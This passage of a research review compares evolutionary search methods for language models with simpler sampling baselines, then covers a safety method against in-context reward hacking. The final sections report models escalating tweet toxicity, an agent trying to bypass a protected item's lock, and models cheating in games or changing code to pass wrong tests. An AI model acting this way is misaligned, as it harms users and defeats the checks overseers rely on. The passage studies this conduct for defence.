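Ng and colleagues tested MultiGA, which uses a language model as a scorer, on a wider range of questions. Their main setup takes its initial candidates from five models: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 2 and Phi-4-Mini. Another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, scores the candidates from 0 to 1 and performs crossover. The program pairs each of the three best candidates with a random partner and drops candidates that score below 0.2. The search stops after five generations or when a candidate scores 1.

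The tasks were writing database queries, Meeting Planning, multiple-choice science questions from the benchmark GPQA, and questions from BBQ, which tests for racial stereotyping. Each test had about 100 to 200 questions. To measure the effect of a mixed starting population, Ng and colleagues ran the same search with initial candidates from a single model. This table gives the accuracies of the main versions, along with the accuracy of a single answer from Qwen3:

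| Source of initial candidates | Database queries | Meeting Planning | GPQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 70.5% | 88.0% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5 | 58.5% | 95.0% | 91.4% | 96.1% |
| Llama 4 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 47.5% | 32.0% | 69.6% | 96.1% |
| No search, one Qwen3 answer | 48.0% | 79.6% | 28.7% | 96.1% |

The mixed start did best on database queries and GPQA, but starting from GPT-5 alone worked better on Meeting Planning, and starting from Llama 4 worked better on BBQ. The experiment provides some evidence about where to get initial candidates but less about the effect of evolution, because it has no best-of-N baseline with the same models and scorer.

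On Meeting Planning, Qwen3 did worse when it used crossover on plans from two other models than when it gave a single answer. It solved 79.6% of the problems with one answer. When it combined plans from Gemma 2 over several generations, the search solved only 32.0%. When it started from Llama 4's plans, the search solved 75.0% and used nearly 14 times as many tokens as the single answer. Qwen3 seems to have done worse because the parent plans were weak. Mind Evolution reduces this risk somewhat, since one in six of its conversations starts without parents.

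The search could also use many more tokens for little gain on easy questions. On BBQ, the mixed start used about 36,600 tokens per question, compared with 168 for one answer from Qwen3, and gained half a percentage point.

The GPQA figures may not reflect the accuracy a user would get. Ng and colleagues write that scoring begins by comparing a candidate's answer with the correct one where possible, and that a match earns a perfect score, which ends the search. If the GPQA runs worked this way, the search had access to the answer key. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time, so an accuracy of 95.9% would be unremarkable. Access to the key would also explain part of the benefit of starting with a mix of models, because five different models are likely to try more of the options than one model.

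### Tests that the model writes itself

A user with a new problem has no answer key. For mathematics and programming, Xu and colleagues therefore had the model write its own tests in their Bidirectional Evolutionary Search. The search is bidirectional because it builds up candidates while breaking the problem down into smaller and smaller sub-goals. The score of candidate $n$ on goal $g$ is

$$s(n,g)=\alpha V_g(n)+(1-\alpha)\,\bar{s}(n,g)$$

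where $V_g(n)$ is the result of the goal's own test, $\bar{s}(n,g)$ is the candidate's average score on the sub-goals of $g$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A candidate that fully passes a goal's own test gets a score of 1 for that goal, whatever its sub-goals. With $\alpha=0.5$, a program that fails the overall test but passes one of two sub-goals scores 0.25 instead of 0. The search thus has something to select on before any candidate solves the whole problem.

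At each step, the program extends a candidate, removes part of it, merges two candidates, moves a useful part from one to another, or joins the beginning of one to the end of another. The steps in a mathematical argument or a piece of code depend on one another, so for these tasks Xu and colleagues prompted the model to make the changes instead of cutting and pasting text.

They tested the method on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. The baselines included majority voting and a tree search, which extends partial answers that the model itself rates as promising. All the search methods had the same compute budget per problem. The results with three sizes of the model Qwen3 were:

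| Method | AIME, 4B | AIME, 8B | AIME, 14B | LiveCodeBench, 4B | LiveCodeBench, 8B | LiveCodeBench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 15.6% | 13.9% | 33.9% | 26.3% | 24.9% | 28.3% |
| Majority vote | 28.3% | 38.3% | 46.7% | 27.8% | 26.3% | 29.4% |
| Tree search | 30.0% | 38.3% | 43.3% | 30.6% | 30.3% | 34.0% |
| Bidirectional Evolutionary Search | 30.0% | 39.4% | 49.4% | 31.9% | 33.1% | 37.1% |

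Most of the improvement on AIME came from sampling more than one answer. The evolutionary search beat majority voting by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points, or one or two of the 60 problems across two years of contests. The standard errors were up to 1.7 points, so this is weak evidence that the search works better than voting.

On LiveCodeBench, the evolutionary search beat majority voting by 4.1 to 7.7 points and tree search by 1.3 to 3.1. Majority voting is a poor fit for code, because two correct programs rarely look alike. The comparison doesn't include best-of-N with the same model-written tests, which would be a more informative baseline. Some or all of the lead over majority voting could come from the tests rather than from recombining programs.

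Xu and colleagues also tried three geometry problems for which a program can compute the exact quality of an answer. One is to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. They added their method to ShinkaEvolve, an existing evolutionary search over programs, and ran both versions three times with GPT-5 and the same budget. The average sum rose from 2.478 to 2.623. The best human result was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.635 with much more compute. Gains on the other two problems were small in absolute terms. The average rose from 2.332 to 2.349 for packing circles into a rectangle, and from 0.023 to 0.026 for placing 13 points so that no three form a very small triangle. Because the baseline was already an evolutionary search, these gains measure what the sub-goals and new operators add to it.

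To separate the effects of the sub-goals and the operators, Xu and colleagues removed each in turn when using the search to produce training data for logic puzzles. Without the operators, the trained model did worse than with the full method. Without the sub-goals, its accuracy was close to or below that of ordinary training. Although this test measured a retrained model, it fits the result of Mind Evolution's stripped-down search. In both experiments, recombination helped little unless the search had good information about what was wrong with its candidates.

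In another of their training experiments, the questions required a model to look up and combine facts from several documents. In 93% of the groups of plain samples, every sample got a reward of zero, so the model could learn nothing from them. Training with data from the evolutionary search raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 4.0% to 9.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 2.1%. However, each training step took 4.8 times as long with the search, which could also use the known answers to recognise a success.

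### Merging answers without scores

Some methods use no fitness score. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, start with $N$ sampled answers. The program then draws $N$ random subsets of $K$ answers, and the model writes one improved answer from each subset. The new answers replace the old ones, and the process repeats. At the end, the program returns one answer at random. With $K=1$, this is ordinary revision. Because the program never selects by quality, any gain must come from how the model uses the answers in its prompt.

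Merging can use work that voting discards. As *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out, an attempt with a wrong final answer may still contain a correct derivation or correctly rule out a case. A model can reuse these parts if it sees the reasoning, but its ability to handle long prompts limits how many attempts it can read at once. Merging small subsets over several rounds eases this limit. With $K=4$, an answer can draw on up to 16 original attempts after two rounds, although the model reads at most four at a time.

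Venkatraman and colleagues tried this on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles whose rules the solver must work out from a few examples. With 16 answers, subsets of four, and ten steps, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 37.78% to 59.31%. The program picks the final answer at random, so the result reflects a typical member of the last population rather than one lucky candidate. But the search needs about 160 model calls per puzzle, and 37.78% is the rate for the model on its own, so the comparison doesn't show that merging is the best use of 160 calls.

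The comparisons with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, are more useful for that purpose. Venkatraman and colleagues report that merging answers beat both revision and purely parallel methods, such as voting, on benchmarks of mathematics, programming, general reasoning and knowledge. Merging even two answers at a time worked much better than revising a single answer. They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning could make a model worse at this kind of search, because it trained the model to solve problems but not to combine attempts. Training on both tasks fixed this.

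The method still relies on the model to recognise good reasoning. If most of the attempts share a mistake, merging will probably spread it, and choosing subsets at random does nothing to remove it. Variety also tends to fall from one round to the next. A larger population slows this loss, but good ideas then take more rounds to spread. Although the search needs no checker, all these benchmarks have known answers or tests that researchers can use to measure success. The results therefore don't show whether merging improves answers that have no reliable test, such as advice on a family dispute.

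Some of the gain from any method that uses several attempts may come from recovering from truncated answers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agentic Reasoning*, compared revision, decomposition and repeated sampling on three frontier models, with the same prompts, token budgets and grading code. They found that repeated sampling did well partly because when one attempt ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, another might finish. Merging could benefit in the same way, since it accepts unfinished reasoning as input. In such cases, a higher token limit for a single answer might bring some of the same gain.

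Zhang and colleagues also warn that counting technical failures as wrong answers, or comparing methods on different items, can reverse a study's conclusion. Two of MultiGA's scores may reflect technical failures. The search that started from Phi-4-Mini scored 0% on Meeting Planning, and its token count is missing. Qwen3's single answers scored 28.7% on GPQA, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, although the same model ran the search that scored 95.9%.

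## Equal-budget comparisons and tests of single operators

When Lee and colleagues removed the critic, hints and comments from Mind Evolution, the remaining search solved fewer travel-planning problems than best-of-N. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether evolutionary searches over programs have the same weakness. They compared well-known systems with two very simple methods on equal budgets in mathematics, optimisation, machine learning competitions and the design of agents. In each area, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the purpose-built system.

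### Two simple baselines

The first baseline, independent sampling, is best-of-N applied to programs.

The second baseline, sequential conditioned sampling, also begins with a batch of independent programs. It then picks a few at random, regardless of score, from those that ran without crashing, adds them and their results to the prompt, and samples the next batch. In the mathematical tests, each batch had 20 programs, each new prompt included three earlier ones, and the process restarted from scratch after ten batches.

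Comparing the two baselines measures the effect of showing the model earlier outputs. Comparing the second baseline with an evolutionary system measures the combined effect of fitness-based parent selection and the system's other machinery, such as islands and archives. These comparisons don't fully separate the effects, because the second baseline's prompt includes the results of its three programs, and the model can build on the best of them. Both baselines also use the scores to pick the final output.

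### Nine mathematical problems

AlphaEvolve's developers at Google DeepMind reported new results on a range of mathematical problems. The system's code isn't public, so Gideoni and colleagues took nine of those problems and ran the open-source ShinkaEvolve instead. ShinkaEvolve and the baselines all used Gemini 2.5 models, the same brief instructions and $20 per problem. These are the results on the four geometry problems, with AlphaEvolve's for reference:

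| Problem | Better | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square: sum of radii | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 11 points in a triangle: smallest area between any three | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
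| 16 points in a plane: longest distance divided by shortest | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. Sequential sampling also beat independent sampling on four problems and lost on two, which suggests that access to earlier programs helps a little. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they could run many programs at once.

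A method can beat ShinkaEvolve and still fall well short of the best known result. On the sphere problem, the baselines found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, but the record was already 592.

The prompt alone can determine the outcome of a comparison like this. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem contains expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the centre. With that advice, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs, but with the brief prompt it did so in only one of three. The advice made both baselines slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to correct mistakes their own system tended to make.

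Changing the problem's formulation could matter more than changing the search. One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, asks for the lowest possible upper bound on a quantity computed from a function and its Fourier transform. The record was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could use functions with more terms. With this change, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. None of the searches could have made the change themselves, because the scoring program fixed the kind of function they could submit.

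### Optimisation tasks and machine learning competitions

The baselines did better still on ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a collection of optimisation problems too hard to solve exactly. ShinkaEvolve and the baselines each wrote 50 programs per task, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues suggest two reasons but tested neither. ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits part of a program instead of rewriting it, which may waste samples when there are only 50. It also builds its programs one after another, so a poor early choice can affect everything that follows.

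The machine-learning comparison used ten past Kaggle competitions and gave each method 24 hours on the same kind of hardware. The purpose-built system was AIDE, which selects programs by fitness and keeps a record of everything it has tried. Sequential sampling beat AIDE in six competitions, and independent sampling beat it in two. Sequential sampling would have won silver medals or better in five competitions, compared with three for each of the other methods.

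Here, seeing earlier programs probably helped, since sequential sampling beat independent sampling in seven of the ten competitions. There is no sign that AIDE gained anything more from selecting by fitness. However, almost no program ran at the first attempt, so for both baselines the researchers had the model debug each program until it worked. Without that feedback, plain sampling would have had hardly any working programs to choose from.

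### Choosing agents by noisy scores

An agent's score depends partly on luck, unlike the score of a program that solves a circle problem, which is the same every time. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS, and independent sampling to design agents for AIME questions. Independent sampling produced 50 designs. Each agent could make up to ten calls per question to the small model GPT-4.1-nano. During the search, each design answered the 30 questions of the 2024 competition three times. The researchers then tested each method's best design on the 2025 questions.

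All three winning designs lost more than 10 percentage points. They also did worse on the new questions than majority voting, which needs no search and simply asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Majority voting lost only about 5 points between the two years, so harder questions probably explain about half of the winning designs' drop.

Luck can explain most of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 repetitions per question. This implies a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points with three repetitions. With that much noise, the highest score among 50 equally good designs would be about 5 points too high on average.

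After three repetitions of the evaluation, independent sampling appeared to have found the best design of the three search methods. That ranking did not hold after ten repetitions, when a run of ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of beating a run of the design from independent sampling.

As a remedy, they suggest scoring every design on a small test, then rescoring the top 20% with more repetitions. This takes about half as much computation as giving every design the larger test. With this procedure, independent sampling found a design that did about as well on the new questions as a majority vote over ten answers. This improved on the earlier result, but a programmer could write the majority vote in a few lines of code.

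*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar disappointment with using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The paper reports that AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple starting design and the best achievable performance. But in the main results, the evolved probes improved on the starting design by less than progress during the search had suggested.

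### The case for the evolutionary systems

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, because running it and the two baselines cost more than $70 each time. A single run is weak evidence, since ShinkaEvolve reached its own published result on the circle problem in only one of three attempts with the same prompt. Another run could have changed several of the nine results in either direction. The comparison doesn't look biased against ShinkaEvolve, though. The researchers tuned some of its settings because it wasn't competitive with the baselines at its defaults. Two of the three researchers had ties to Sakana AI, the company that developed ShinkaEvolve, and Robert Lange, ShinkaEvolve's first author, helped with the runs.

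The budgets were also modest by some standards. According to *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), published runs of such systems range from about 150 model calls to 204,800 candidates. An evolutionary search might gain more from a large budget, because it can keep building on its best programs after plain sampling has levelled off. Gideoni and colleagues think their results would hold at larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, which spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found that a very simple evolutionary search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs. But that search was still evolutionary, so the study is evidence against complicated systems, not against evolution.

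*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports that evolutionary search beat plain sampling on an equal budget. Both methods searched for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Each got 64 proposals from Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same task prompt, scorer and rule for choosing the final program. Evolutionary search used 16 proposals for its initial population and the other 48 for 12 rounds of four mutations. Its best score kept rising as it used more proposals, while plain sampling improved little after the first few. Each method had ten runs, which makes the result more reliable than one from a single run. But the comparison covers only one task and one small model, and the scores come from the same 16 records of network traffic that guided the search.

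These mixed results fit the theory that evolution helps when good outputs are rare and children keep their parents' quality. None of these comparisons includes a safety score, but the best-of-7 comparison in a later section does.

### What a discovery shows

The best-known evidence for evolutionary search is the discoveries made with it. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, added to these using OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. One of their problems is to fit as many 1s as possible into an 11-by-21 grid of 0s and 1s, where no three rows and three columns may have a 1 at all nine places where they cross. Mathematicians had already proved that such a grid could have at most 116, and the search found one with 116. It also found the exact maximum for two other grid sizes and produced lower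 bounds for 41 more, at about $15 to $30 each.

The grids are valid however the search arrived at them, since a program can check every combination of rows and columns. Whether evolution was necessary is a separate question, and answering it would take a control in which the same models write the same number of programs independently. Bhan and colleagues don't report one, and several other things could explain their success:

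- They designed a scoring rule specifically for this problem, which gave partial credit to a second grid that still broke the rules.
- After the first 100 iterations, they brought in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and they found that getting close to the upper bounds required such models.
- They know of no earlier explicit lower bounds for the open cases, so almost any valid grid would have set a record.

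Two of the seven programs that settled a new case or matched a known value did little more than print a finished grid. In principle, a model could write such a program in a single attempt.

AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres are harder to dismiss, because nothing that Gideoni and colleagues tried for $20 came close. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and started from more expert knowledge, so the final number doesn't show how much of the gap is due to selection and mutation.

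Deployment is also weak evidence that evolutionary search outperforms independent sampling. If a company replaces one of its programs with an evolved one, we learn only that the new program beat the old one in the company's tests. The old program may have been easy to beat, and the best of 1,000 independent samples might have beaten it too. Published successes are also biased evidence, since a search that finds nothing rarely leads to a paper.

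### Searching without scores

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, came close to removing selection from an evolutionary search. They evolved agents for four benchmarks of question answering, fact-checking and following instructions, using ShinkaEvolve and a similar system called AdaEvolve. Each run made 80 proposals, and each setting had three runs. In some runs, the search received no scores at all, so it built new agents from old ones without knowing which were good. The table gives average results on new questions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

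| Use of scores | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| None; the last working agent is the result | 0.504 | 0.591 |
| None during the search, then tests to choose the best agent | 0.678 | 0.640 |
| Full scores for every agent during the search | 0.697 | 0.709 |

With ShinkaEvolve, testing the agents after a blind search accounted for about 90% of the improvement from the first row to the last, and scores during the search accounted for about 10%. With AdaEvolve, testing afterward accounted for about 40% and scores during the search for about 60%. Scores during the search therefore made a real difference to AdaEvolve, although three-quarters of the 7-point gain came from a single benchmark, HoVer, which tests fact-checking.

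The blind search in the middle row resembles Gideoni and colleagues' second baseline, except that the model isn't given the earlier programs' scores. It used only about a quarter as much evaluation as the search with full scores. With an equal evaluation budget, it could have tried many more agents, so the table may overstate the value of scores during the search.

Luo and colleagues then developed EvalAlloc, a method that needs fewer evaluations to score agents. It tests the first ten agents on all 300 questions and each later agent on 60, of which 54 are the same for every agent. After the search, it runs a knockout in which agents answer more questions each round and the weakest drop out. EvalAlloc averaged 0.708 with ShinkaEvolve and 0.723 with AdaEvolve, using about half as many evaluations as full scoring. Its lead over full scoring is often smaller than the variation between runs,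 so the reduction in evaluations is better established than the improvement in results. In further tests with ShinkaEvolve, leaving out the knockout lowered the average by 1.7 points, and choosing the 60 questions at random lowered it by 2.9.

Shared questions help because some questions are harder than others. If two agents, $a$ and $b$, each answer the same $k$ questions, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

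$$\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2-2\sigma_{ab}}{k}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of their scores on single questions and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, which is large if they tend to fail on the same questions. With separate random questions, the covariance term disappears. Suppose both agents answer 70% of questions correctly and their results have a correlation of 0.8. With 60 separate questions each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. With 60 shared questions, it is about 3.7.

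Even so, many comparisons remain unreliable. Luo and colleagues replayed earlier searches and compared pairs of agents whose scores on all 300 questions were within 3 points of each other. They ranked 73% of these pairs correctly when both agents answered the same 60 well-chosen questions and a statistical model filled in the missing answers. They ranked 63% correctly when each agent answered a separate random set of questions. Guessing would rank 50% correctly.

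### Changing the mutation operator

Several experiments change how the search produces children but keep selection the same. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) uses a language model to mutate equations in a search for ones that fit a dataset. Accuracy fell when the model was replaced with a classical operator that swaps a random part of an equation for another random part. The test covered two datasets with five runs each. It supports using a language model for mutation, but it doesn't show that mutating an old equation works better than asking the same model for a new one.

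In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the model instead of the operator. They ran the same search with 15 models on eight tasks, including planning delivery-style routes, writing prompts and finding equations. For each task, every search started from the same population and lasted 30 generations. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

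A model's ability to solve the task without a search predicted only part of its final result. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 42.8 on a normalised scale without the search and 81.6 after it, while GPT-4o went from 53.3 to 77.4. How often a model improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its starting ability did, and the novelty of its solutions explained almost none. Successful searches tended to make many small improvements to similar solutions, while less successful ones kept jumping to different kinds of solution.

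Part of this finding is nearly true by definition, since a search that often improves on its best solution will usually end with a good one. The rate at which children beat the parents in their prompts is a related but more informative measure, similar to the one Brandenberger and colleagues' model uses to predict whether evolution is worthwhile. Adding this rate to starting ability and the distance between parents and children raised the share of variation explained from 20% to 37%. Large changes predicted worse results on their own, but not once the researchers controlled for this rate.

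None of these searches removed crossover, mutation or selection. In the closest thing to an intervention, some of the children were written by a second model, whose children rarely improved on their parents. The more children it wrote, the worse the results became on route planning and bin packing. The effect on prompt writing was weaker and less regular. The two models had similar ability without a search, but they may have differed in other ways too. The study also didn't include best-of-N with as many samples as the search used, so it is stronger evidence about which model to use in a search than about whether to search.

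Controlling the size of mutations might help if small improvements matter. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) tried this in *ELMER* with trading rules for futures on American shares, silver and Treasury bonds. They measured a mutation's size by how often parent and child gave different trading signals on the same market data. When they asked a model for a "low", "medium" or "high" mutation, the requested size had almost no correlation with the measured size (0.02). The correlation rose to 0.82 after they trained the model on examples of each strength and then on pairs of better and worse responses to the same request.

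They compared seven mutation operators in 252 searches of 1,000 evaluations each, using the same selection methods for all seven. The table shows some of the average results, measured by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's excess return by its volatility:

| Mutation operator | Data used for selection | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Classical edits to the code | 1.19 | 0.35 |
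| Model trained on examples of each strength | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| The same model after training on pairs | 1.44 | 0.45 |

Training on pairs gave much better control, raised the score that the search was selecting for, and found good scores sooner. None of the extra improvement carried over to later market data, where the average was slightly lower than before that training. All the trained operators lost more than half of their score on later data. This is the same problem as choosing lucky agents, and changes in the markets probably made it worse.

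### Crossover with execution records

*GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of crossover that give the model different information but have the same evaluation budget. The search starts with five hand-designed agents, selects parents by tournament, and prompts a model to combine two of them and add something new in the same step. In one version, the model sees the parents' code and overall scores. In the other, it also sees records of up to three successful and six failed runs by each parent, but not the correct answers.

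On MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions in 11 languages, the records raised test accuracy from 56.7% to 91.6%. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, they raised it from 56.7% to 58.0%, a gain of two or three tasks out of 200. The large gain on MGSM seems to have come mainly from fixing the format of the answers. Error messages in the records showed that answers were of the wrong type, and successful children converted theirs to the right one. The hand-designed agents had scored at most 12.5%, but the model couldn't have identified the formatting mistake from that score alone.

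Both versions used selection, crossover and mutation, so the experiment measures the value of feedback, as did Lee and colleagues' test of adding the checker's comments to Mind Evolution. It doesn't show that combining two parents helped. Measuring what crossover adds would require a version in which the model revises a single parent with the same kind of records, which Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report. AFlow, which uses tree search instead of a genetic algorithm, reached 92.0% on MGSM with the same number of evaluated candidates, although GRAFT did better on the other five test sets.

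## A safety experiment on agents: LLM-based Constraint Optimization

Most evolutionary searches are used to raise a task score. Wan and colleagues used one to limit the damage a model does while optimizing for such a score. In their method, LLM-based Constraint Optimization (LCO), the model first writes safety rules for its task. The program then runs one generation of evolutionary search each time the model writes a text or chooses an action. GPT-4 agents became much safer by the researchers' measures, but it's less clear that crossover and mutation contributed much to the improvement.

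### In-context reward hacking

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) described the underlying problem in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. A model pursues a stated goal, sees the result, and tries again with that result in its prompt. As it gets better at the goal, it may also do more harm of a kind the goal doesn't mention. The model's weights don't change, so this differs from harmful behavior caused by fine-tuning, which can appear in the first reply.

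Suppose a user wants tweets that attract attention. The program repeatedly shows the model its last tweet and asks for a more engaging version. Provocative tweets tend to get more reactions, so the tweets may become more insulting with each revision, although nobody asked for insults. Researchers call this setting output refinement.

In the other setting, policy refinement, the agent changes its actions instead of its text. For example, an agent might have to delete every to-do item with "Test" in the title, but the app blocks one deletion because the item is protected. The agent could skip the item and tell the user, or it could treat the error as an obstacle and try to remove the protection.

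More recent models have the same weakness. *COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from incorrect tests and found many cases in which they changed their programs to satisfy those tests instead of keeping correct code. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had agents play a series of text games with the earlier games in their prompts. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover a way to cheat, but after cheating once, they almost always cheated again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this setup. If one hack makes the next more likely, that is a good reason to check each action before it enters the agent's history, as LCO does.

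### The procedure

LCO has two parts, which Wan and colleagues call self-thought and evolutionary sampling. They work as follows:

1. Before the task begins, the agent's own model receives a description of it and writes a list of safety constraints. The program adds this list to the task prompt. This happens once per task.
2. Whenever the agent has to produce a tweet or an action, the program samples five candidates with the extended prompt.
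3. The program scores them for safety. Google's Perspective API rates the toxicity of tweets, and GPT-4o rates actions.
4. The model crosses the candidates with the best scores and mutates those with the worst. For tweets, each operator produces two children.
5. GPT-4o compares all the old and new candidates and picks one. If every action is significantly unsafe, it can reject them all, and the agent halts.

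In symbols, the first step turns the goal $u$ into

$$u' = u \oplus c$$

where $c$ is the list of constraints and $\oplus$ means joining the two texts. The final choice comes from

$$Y = Y_o \cup Y_c \cup Y_m$$

where $Y_o$ contains the original samples, $Y_c$ the children made by crossover and $Y_m$ those made by mutation.

For tweets, $Y$ has nine members. Each revision takes ten calls to a language model (five for the samples, four for the children and one for the selection), whereas an ordinary agent makes one. Only the selected tweet goes into the next prompt, so LCO in effect adds a small search to each revision.

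Mutating the worst candidates is unusual, since most evolutionary searches build on the best. It may turn a bad candidate into an acceptable one, but it uses model calls on the outputs with the least worth keeping. For tweets, the crossover prompt asks for a coherent text that combines the key ideas of both parents, and the mutation prompt just asks for a rewrite. Neither mentions safety, so any pressure towards it has to come from the constraints, the scores and the final selection.

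The mutation prompt for actions is more specific. It forbids the tool used in the original action and suggests changes such as replacing "delete" with "edit" or "ignore". This is a sensible way to add variety, because five samples of an agent's next action may well be identical, which is also why Wan and colleagues adjust the number of children to the number of distinct actions. But editing an item is an obvious way around a ban on deleting it, so the operator can produce the workaround that LCO is supposed to prevent, and GPT-4o then has to reject it.

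### The to-do list in practice

The agent experiments used ToolEmu, a test environment by Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) in which a language model simulates the software tools. When the agent tries to delete a file or send money, the simulator generates a plausible response and nothing real happens. Privacy leaks make up 19.0% of the risks in the tasks, financial losses make up 16.1%, and the rest include physical danger, security breaches and lost data. Wan and colleagues added errors to the simulated responses to see whether the agents would act unsafely in response.

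In the to-do list task, the ordinary agent found three items with "Test" in the title. It couldn't delete the first because other workflows depended on it, or the second because it was protected. The agent then tried to get around the protection by changing the second item's status, but the app blocked this too. It deleted the third item, kept retrying the other two, and finally apologised to the user. The run counted as unsafe because the agent tried to bypass the protection, even though it failed.

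The LCO agent found two items, both with dependencies. It tried once to delete each, then stopped and asked the user to remove the dependencies first.

The second agent behaved better, but its test was easier. ToolEmu generates new responses in every run, and the second run had no protected item and nothing the agent could delete. Wan and colleagues write that the LCO agent skipped the protected item and deleted the others, which doesn't match the run they print. The two runs illustrate what they want from LCO but don't show that it caused the difference.

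### Measuring toxicity and unsafe behavior

For tweets, the main measure is the toxicity growth rate, the share of runs in which toxicity tends to rise. Perspective scores every tweet in a run, and the researchers compare each pair of tweets. A pair is concordant if the later tweet is more toxic and discordant if it is less toxic. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ tweets, Kendall's rank correlation is

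$$\kappa = \frac{C-D}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

The growth rate is the share of runs in which $\kappa$ is above zero. If four successive tweets have toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, five of the six pairs are concordant and one is discordant. That gives $\kappa = 4/6 \approx 0.67$, so the run counts as having rising toxicity.

If toxicity fluctuated at random, this measure would still count about half of the runs as rising, so we should expect roughly 50% even without reward hacking. The measure also ignores how toxic the tweets are. A run that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as rising, while a run that stays near 0.9 may not.

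For agent tasks, GPT-4 labels a run unsafe if the agent pursued its goal in a harmful or unintended way. The researchers call the share of unsafe runs the in-context reward hacking occurrence rate. GPT-4 also compares each run with one by the ordinary agent to judge which is safer, and rates helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 10.

The prompt for spotting unsafe runs includes a list of possible safety constraints. If these are the constraints from the self-thought step, the LCO agent had some of the grading criteria in advance and the ordinary agent didn't.

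### Results

Wan and colleagues compared LCO with three other agents. The ordinary agent had no safety instructions. Self Defense is the self-checking method described earlier, and Goal Priority is a prompt that simply tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. These are the results for three of the four models:

| Model | Method | Runs with rising toxicity | Unsafe runs | Judged safer than ordinary agent | Helpfulness |
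|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Ordinary agent | 76.00% | 22.22% | – | 7.57 |
| | Self-check | 74.46% | 6.99% | 0.33 | 4.17 |
| | Safety-priority prompt | 70.00% | 16.23% | 0.67 | 7.58 |
| | LCO | 36.73% | 6.99% | 0.70 | 7.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Ordinary agent | 68.75% | 21.53% | – | 6.69 |
| | Self-check | 60.00% | 16.67% | 0.43 | 4.35 |
| | Safety-priority prompt | 35.00% | 17.36% | 0.64 | 7.47 |
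| | LCO | 42.85% | 4.17% | 0.82 | 7.06 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Ordinary agent | 85.00% | 33.10% | – | 6.22 |
| | Self-check | 57.89% | 9.79% | 0.38 | 4.37 |
| | Safety-priority prompt | 70.00% | 14.58% | 0.59 | 7.70 |
| | LCO | 52.63% | 6.29% | 0.70 | 6.36 |

With the fourth model, GPT-3.5, LCO lowered the share of runs with rising toxicity from 54.54% to 46.15% and the share of unsafe runs from 31.69% to 6.99%.

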